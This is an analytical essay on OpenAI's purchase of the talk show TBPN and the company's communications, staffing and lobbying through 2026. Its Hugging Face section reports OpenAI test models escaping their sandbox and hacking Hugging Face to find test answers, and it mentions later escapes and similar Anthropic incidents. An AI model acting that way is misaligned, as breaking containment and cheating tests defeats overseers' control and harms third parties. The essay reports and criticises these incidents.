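The clearest example of outside work is a small one, a livestream for OpenAI's training site on 19 May. Tyler Cosgrove, TBPN's head of engineering, who also appears on air, took part. OpenAI Academy's *On the air with AI*, which has a replay in its section for news organisations, describes the event as a look behind the scenes at TBPN. The other speaker was Evan Hirsch, a former NBC News producer whose job at OpenAI is to get the news industry to adopt its products.

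OpenAI would probably call this training, but it is also marketing, since Hirsch's job is to win users and the audience were possible customers. Cosgrove builds TBPN's internal software, so he was a natural choice to show other broadcasters what AI can do for a small studio. Simo had something more ambitious in mind when she wrote about innovating "on how we bring AI to the world".

No other case seems to be documented. The interview that Coogan and Abruscato gave the Television Academy does not count, because they were promoting their own show. The promise that worried critics most is also the hardest to check, because companies rarely name the people who work on their advertisements. Coogan and Hays may have worked on OpenAI's campaigns all year, and an outsider would not find out unless somebody told a reporter.

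### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing for hacking ability had got out of the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to look for the test answers. TBPN's independence mattered for a story like this, which was embarrassing to OpenAI and too big to ignore.

TBPN led the half-hour cut of its 22 July show with the story, and published it as *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026). One of the hosts told viewers plainly that "an OpenAI cyber test escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face". He then read out criticism from Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks and thought OpenAI should have checked its own systems for weaknesses before running such tests. He also passed on the economist Alex Tabarrok's point that Hugging Face had to defend itself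 with a Chinese model because the American ones it asked for help refused.

Cosgrove and the host then argued over whether this was misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued something their makers did not want. Cosgrove said "maybe", but stressed that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test. The host disagreed and thought it reasonable to say the models "went too far". He said that a student may take a calculator into an exam but not store the answers in it, and that a cage fighter may punch his opponent but not the referee.

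It was a decent discussion, and the host took the side less convenient for OpenAI. But Cosgrove, who had done promotional work for OpenAI two months earlier, made the best case for the company on air. His view was common, and the investor Bill Gurley had posted a more dismissive version of it. There is no reason to think that OpenAI asked Cosgrove to say it, but viewers had no way to be sure.

The host also said that OpenAI's finished products are "very cautious", and described how careful its coding tool, Codex, had been when he asked it to send him a text message. He may well have been right, but he was an OpenAI employee vouching for the company's product while covering one of its failures. In the first 15 minutes, nobody on the programme reminded viewers that OpenAI owned it. By contrast, the technology columnist Casey Newton began his column on the break-in by disclosing that his fiancé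 works at Anthropic.

Cosgrove and the host noted that they hadn't seen the instructions OpenAI gave the models. Cosgrove expected full reports within a week or two. Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that industry executives didn't want to wait. *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links to a letter that state attorneys general sent to OpenAI and a House committee's request for a briefing.

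TBPN and the independent press therefore agreed on the main facts but emphasised different things. TBPN's opening discussion was mostly about whether the models had misbehaved, while Fortune and the politicians asked what OpenAI owed everyone else. This was partly because TBPN was reacting to the first news. The show later returned to the subject, and StationLM's *Hugging Face Security Breach by OpenAI Models* lists a 6 August episode whose title begins with "More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face".

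### Paoletta's assessment

The harshest judgement of TBPN's coverage since the sale is in *Autonomous Agents*, Kyle Paoletta's December 2026 article in Columbia Journalism Review about podcasts made by and for AI insiders. He writes that the hosts' analysis "hews close" to the wish of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders to shape regulation to suit themselves, and finds this "hardly surprising" given who owns the show. He also quotes Hays's reaction to the break-in: "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem."

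The quotation is a fair sample of how the hosts think. They look at most news as investors would, and a security failure is good for companies that sell security. But it is one sentence from a programme that runs about 15 hours a week, and Hays would probably have said the same thing in 2025. The 22 July show also opened with a joke song called "Regulate Me", in which an inventor begs Washington to stop him. The hosts introduced it as a single by the heads of the AI companies, so they were at least willing to make fun of the position Paoletta thinks they share.

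Paoletta's other examples weaken the link he draws between friendly coverage and ownership. OpenAI doesn't own Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, yet Patel also skipped the legal questions about the break-in and compared the models' teamwork to the army of Philip II of Macedon. The investors who host *All-In* went further than anyone on TBPN. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, they discussed whether he was part of a plot. Programmes like these are friendly to the industry because their hosts belong to it or admire it, and that was true of TBPN before OpenAI bought it. Above Avalon notes that publicists across Silicon Valley decided early on that the show was a "safe space". So its friendliness in 2026 is not evidence that OpenAI has interfered.

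The hosts also aren't consistently kinder to OpenAI than to its competitors. On 24 April, three weeks after the sale, TBPN played a clip in which the chip analyst Dylan Patel called Anthropic the leader and said OpenAI was "cooked", though he then explained why it would still sell everything it could produce. The 19 May newsletter led with Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, joining Anthropic. OpenAI had bought TBPN partly to improve its own communications, but in August, according to StationLM's summaries, the show described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a credible voice for the industry. StationLM's *Google DeepMind* adds that the same episode named Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as an ideal spokesman.

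Such moments are encouraging, though by Lehane's own argument OpenAI has good reason to tolerate them.

### A comparison that could settle it

To find out whether the sale changed the coverage, someone would have to compare similar stories about OpenAI and its rivals from before and after April 2026. Model launches are the easiest place to start. TBPN discussed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Readers could rate the transcripts from 0 (hostile) to 10 (admiring) without knowing the dates or seeing the companies' names.

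Suppose stories about OpenAI scored 6 on average before the sale and 7 after it. If stories about rivals also rose from 6 to 7, either the hosts had become more positive about everyone or the models had improved. If the rivals stayed at 6, the extra point for OpenAI would need explaining. The researcher would need dozens of stories, because one bad launch could easily move the average of a small sample by a point. She should also measure how long each story ran and check whether the hosts asked guests any awkward questions, since leaving things out would not affect the tone of what remained.

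Bad news about OpenAI and Anthropic allows a closer comparison. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and published an account of three similar incidents, which CSIS also links to. Both companies had let models out of a test, and the stories broke within weeks of each other, so a difference in how TBPN treated them would be useful evidence. But OpenAI's case came first and was better known, and two stories from after the sale cannot show what the hosts would have done before it.

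Transcripts and summaries of many TBPN episodes are online and could be used for a comparison, but nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026.

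## How did OpenAI communicate in the months after the note?

On 3 April, the day after the note, Simo told staff that she was taking several weeks of medical leave, so she had no time to show what she meant by leaving the standard playbook behind. She had had a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that affects heart rate and blood flow. In her memo, quoted by Axios, she wrote that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies throughout her time at OpenAI and had "pushed a little too far".

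The leave lasted three months and went worse than she had hoped. On 9 July she announced that she would give up her post and stay on as a part-time adviser (Stanciuc, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*, 2026). Brockman had taken over her products in April and kept them. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, divided the rest of her duties, and OpenAI did not plan to hire a successor (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026). OpenAI's conduct after 3 April is therefore poor evidence of what Simo had planned, though it is good evidence of how the company communicates.

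### Ten months without a communications chief

Just after OpenAI bought TBPN, and at about the same time as Simo's leave, chief marketing officer Kate Rouch announced that she was stepping down to recover from cancer. Rouch had overseen the communications team. Gary Briggs, a former chief marketing officer of Meta, filled in for her and began looking for a permanent replacement.

Accounts differ on who ran the team after that. OpenAI had temporarily put Lindsey Held Bolton in charge when Hannah Wong resigned, but Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* that Chris Lehane had led the team since Wong left in January. Bolton may have managed it day to day under Lehane, or Lehane may have taken over only after Rouch left.

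For much of 2026, Lehane was in charge of the talk show TBPN, OpenAI's press office and the company's political work. John Gruber's joke in April that the show answered to OpenAI's "head of PR" was more accurate than Lehane's title suggested.

OpenAI was meanwhile trying to fill Wong's job. In the spring it offered the post to Jill Hazelbaker, a senior executive at Uber, who turned it down. In the summer it hired a recruiting firm, Daversa Partners. *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge*, by Umoh, reports that by late September the company still had not decided how senior the job should be. The new chief might report to Brockman or to the chief marketing officer, but the marketing post was also vacant. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the company had hired Colin Fleming from the software company ServiceNow in May, but only as chief marketing officer for business.

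Hazelbaker changed her mind in the autumn. On 3 November OpenAI announced that she would start in early December as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to Brockman. According to *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the role was new and broader than a typical communications chief's. It covers the company's reputation, brand, social media and partnerships as well as its communications. Such a job is not unusual. Hazelbaker had the same title at Uber, and had earlier worked at Google and Snap.

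In the announcement she called AI "the most profound technological shift of our lifetime". Simo had said much the same in April and concluded that ordinary corporate communications did not suit OpenAI. Seven months later, starting from the same view of AI, the company hired one of the technology industry's best-known communications executives. Neither OpenAI nor TBPN appears to have said whether the show will move from Lehane to her.

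### Lehane's channels

In public, OpenAI relied most on channels it already had, above all its newsletter *The Prompt*, although Lehane had talked in April of new "franchises" and channels. OpenAI was publishing the newsletter weekly and had put out 58 issues by June. Its writers describe themselves as "DC people", and many of the subjects they chose that spring would interest few readers outside Washington: a stronger federal body for AI safety, a national supply of computing power, and state laws on AI. They also endorsed legislation in the newsletter for the first time, including the bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act.

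OpenAI aimed some of the material at a wider public. In May, its *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimated that at least four million people in the United States had used ChatGPT in March to plan, start, run or expand a business. Most ran businesses such as restaurants, online stores or beauty practices, not technology companies. In August, OpenAI's Forum (2026) posted a talk with Ted Taylor, a retired semiconductor executive who owns three franchise restaurants and a mobile pet-grooming service. The talk drew about 4,900 views.

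In *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), another issue of the newsletter, OpenAI's economists found that people whose jobs faced a higher near-term risk of automation were no more worried about losing them than most other workers were, but wanted more control over how their employers used AI. OpenAI sells AI to those employers, so it was passing on a demand that some of its customers might not welcome. This is closer to the conversation Simo described than the small-business figures are, because it covers what workers want from AI as well as what AI can do for them.

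In June *The Prompt* announced a tracker of public feeling about AI with the words "We built an AI sentiment tracker and guess what…". Companies often run such trackers for their brands, asking the same questions at intervals to see whether opinion has changed. OpenAI could use one to learn what people fear and change its products or policies accordingly, or to find out which messages work. The announcement fits either use, and a company with a reputation to repair would probably do both.

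Lehane also gave interviews about AI's unpopularity. Two weeks after the note, he said AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about the technology (Angelo, 2026). Industry leaders were facing personal attacks at the time, and Lehane wanted them to tone down their rhetoric.

In May he went further in an interview reported in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI*. He said bad politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. He also suggested that companies and government had become so dependent on each other that managing AI might take a new kind of public-private body. "You can't talk beyond people or above people," he said. "You need to talk with people". The first proposal matters most here because OpenAI's head of communications was in effect saying that communications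 would not be enough. If people dislike AI partly because they expect others to get the money, a talk show can't reassure them, though a share of the money might.

### The press office at work

OpenAI kept using the methods a traditional press office would recommend. In August its leaders gave TIME extensive interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). In September Altman spoke to Axios about how AI would help people with ideas start companies. Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026) reported his enthusiasm but added a "reality check" that most people are not dreamers and don't feel they have the time or AI skills to build a start-up on the side. An interviewer on a company's own channel has less reason to add such a caveat.

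The most awkward example was a clip from a podcast interview with Altman, which Vanity Fair posted on 5 October. The magazine's editorial director, Mark Guiducci, asked Altman whether he knew of Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter killed herself after talking to ChatGPT and who had written about it in the New York Times. Altman did not. Guiducci had just said that ChatGPT did not tell the daughter to kill herself when an OpenAI publicist interrupted from behind the camera. She said he had two minutes left and that she would "like to move on", and asked to spend the remaining time on the future of AI.

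According to James (2026), in *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide*, Altman looked puzzled and said he could stay a few minutes longer. The publicist insisted that they had to leave, but Altman still answered Guiducci's question about whether AI companies should share chat logs to help improve mental health treatment. He said they should not release people's private data without consent, though he wanted to work with experts on the problem. James reports no comment from OpenAI on the interruption, so Altman's decision to answer is the nearest thing to a response from the company.

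The publicist asked for a different subject as well as a quick finish. Publicists often limit interviews, and Altman may have had somewhere to be, but a tight schedule does not explain the request to change the subject. This was one employee's decision on one afternoon, and Altman overruled her. Still, Guiducci was offering the kind of serious conversation that Simo had said OpenAI should encourage, on an independent programme and at no cost to the company, and the publicist tried to steer him towards something more pleasant.

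OpenAI also continued to lobby. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, reports that OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from just under $1.8 million to nearly $3 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the company spent $1.02 million, its highest quarterly total up to then. That quarter ended two days before the note, so the figure can't show whether OpenAI lobbied more after buying TBPN. But the company was already expanding this traditional method of corporate persuasion when Simo called the usual methods unsuitable.

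The company also hired staff for state policy, among them a former aide to the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Congress has been unable to pass technology laws, so OpenAI encourages large states to adopt similar rules, which then work as a national standard. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism". Axios reports that OpenAI had already influenced the AI transparency laws in California and New York.

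### Explaining AI, reaching insiders or winning arguments

Simo and Lehane both described OpenAI's aim as explaining AI to the public. The posts for small businesses and the research on workers fit that aim, as does Hazelbaker's new job, which OpenAI says is meant to "deepen public understanding of AI". But the known audiences are small, and much of what OpenAI chose to explain was good news, such as the number of people running businesses with ChatGPT. A restaurant owner would learn more from that than a bookkeeper who wants to know whether she will still have clients in five years.

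The evidence that OpenAI wanted to reach people in technology and business is stronger for TBPN than for its other communications. But Altman courted the show's core audience elsewhere too. He told David Senra, who hosts a podcast about entrepreneurs, that AI could help people start smaller companies, and ITPro's *We are about to see the greatest boom* reports that he said the industry had work to do to convince them. Fleming's appointment also fits, since his job is to market OpenAI to businesses. All of this amounts to selling products to likely customers, which is sensible for OpenAI and can be explained without a theory about AGI.

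By the autumn, political persuasion was the best documented of OpenAI's aims. Lehane's team had been collecting policy proposals since August to release after the midterm elections on 3 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, call the plan a "policy and PR blitz". It included mandatory safeguards for the most powerful AI systems, which Lehane called "speed limits", and agreements with communities near new data centres. OpenAI would also propose state laws giving residents a say in how companies build the centres and what benefits residents receive. It also wanted people to call the centres "AI compute campuses" instead of data centres.

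Lehane privately sent a memo on the politics of AI to about six people who might run for president in 2028, a few members of Congress and other prominent politicians, according to IT之家's *OpenAI喊话2028美大选候选人* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. Politico published the memo the day before the midterms. In it, Lehane imagines Democratic candidates at an early event in 2028 raising their hands for a moratorium on data centres, and the United States losing its lead in AI to China six months later. He compares such a pledge to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, which many Democrats later regretted. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (2026), Lehane also blamed probable Chinese influence operations for some of the social media posts claiming that AI construction was raising electricity bills. Even if he is right about who was behind those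 posts, AI construction could still be raising bills.

Lehane (2026) made the case publicly in *2028*, published in *The Prompt* the day after the elections. He likens the moment to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered Americans the New Deal, and asks candidates for a "third path" between letting AI advance without limits and leaving it to "a self-appointed elite". He also cites his own polling, in which 66% of voters support continued AI development, including 53% who want stronger safeguards, and another 24% favour a pause. He presents this as support for going ahead, but the figures imply that 77% of voters want either stronger safeguards or a pause, and only 13% want development to continue without stronger safeguards.

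Lehane expects voters to become friendlier to AI as they get used to it, since regular users tend to trust it more than other people do. But their trust may be why they started using it. People who distrust AI are presumably slower to start, and if so, giving them a chatbot would not necessarily change their minds.

A company can properly argue for policies it likes, and Lehane signed his essay. Companies have also communicated this way for a very long time. A railway or an oil company with an unpopular project would have hired lobbyists, commissioned polls, written to candidates and looked for a nicer name. TBPN was a new addition to this work, but there is no public evidence that Lehane used the show's staff for any of it.

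### Can better messages repair distrust?

Altman has said that the AI industry has done a "terrible job" of explaining the technology's benefits to ordinary people. Umoh also reports that Altman thinks that if people misunderstand how OpenAI handles safety, the company is to blame for explaining itself badly. This view assumes that people who distrust OpenAI have misunderstood something.

Some of them may have understood perfectly well. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, Fortune reported that the company's agents had again escaped from a secure environment and that it was pausing training for a second time. In October, Fortune reported that OpenAI had disclosed four more incidents. Someone whom that news made nervous doesn't need a better storyteller. Forlini notes that OpenAI has also faced criticism for telling the public too little about its operations. The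 remedy for that communication failure is to disclose more, which takes no special talent for marketing.

In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article in TIME, Johnson (2026) writes that most American voters do not expect the heads of AI companies to put society first. These voters doubt the judgement or motives of the people in charge, even if they know a good deal about AI, so a message from those people is unlikely to change their minds.

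Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to Lehane's essay on similar grounds. She told TechCrunch that the New Deal used state power to benefit society, whereas Lehane was writing for a private company that wanted policies for its own gain. In *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США*, a Ukrainian account of the TechCrunch story, Сизов (2026) adds that the original New Deal protected workers and restrained corporate power, and that it is less clear how Lehane would hold AI companies responsible for the economic disruption they cause.

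Lehane can answer this by pointing out that several of his proposals concern conduct. Mandatory safeguards would limit what OpenAI can do, and sharing AI's profits would cost it money. Brennan herself saw the essay as a marked change from OpenAI's agenda a year earlier, which focused on faster development and fewer regulatory barriers. But most of these were still proposals in November, so voters who distrust the company have good reason to wait and see which ones it accepts when a legislature drafts them as bills.

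Recent polling on AI is unfavorable for OpenAI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In a Pew survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Umoh cites an August Pew survey in which 8% were more excited than concerned, down from 18% in 2021.

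Other surveys are less bleak. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in early October that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. A change that fast may be partly chance, and several more months of polling would be needed to show a trend. Wording may explain why the result looks so much better than Pew's, because people can view AI favourably and still be more worried than excited about it.

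Opinion outside the United States also complicates the critics' argument. In 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in many of those countries can use the same ChatGPT and read about the same break-ins, so OpenAI's conduct can't be the whole reason so many Americans dislike AI. Disputes within the United States, such as those over data centres, probably account for some of it.

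None of these surveys can measure what TBPN has done for OpenAI. Even if all of the show's roughly 70,000 viewers were American adults, they would be only about one in 4,000 American adults, so a typical national poll of 1,000 people would probably include none of them.
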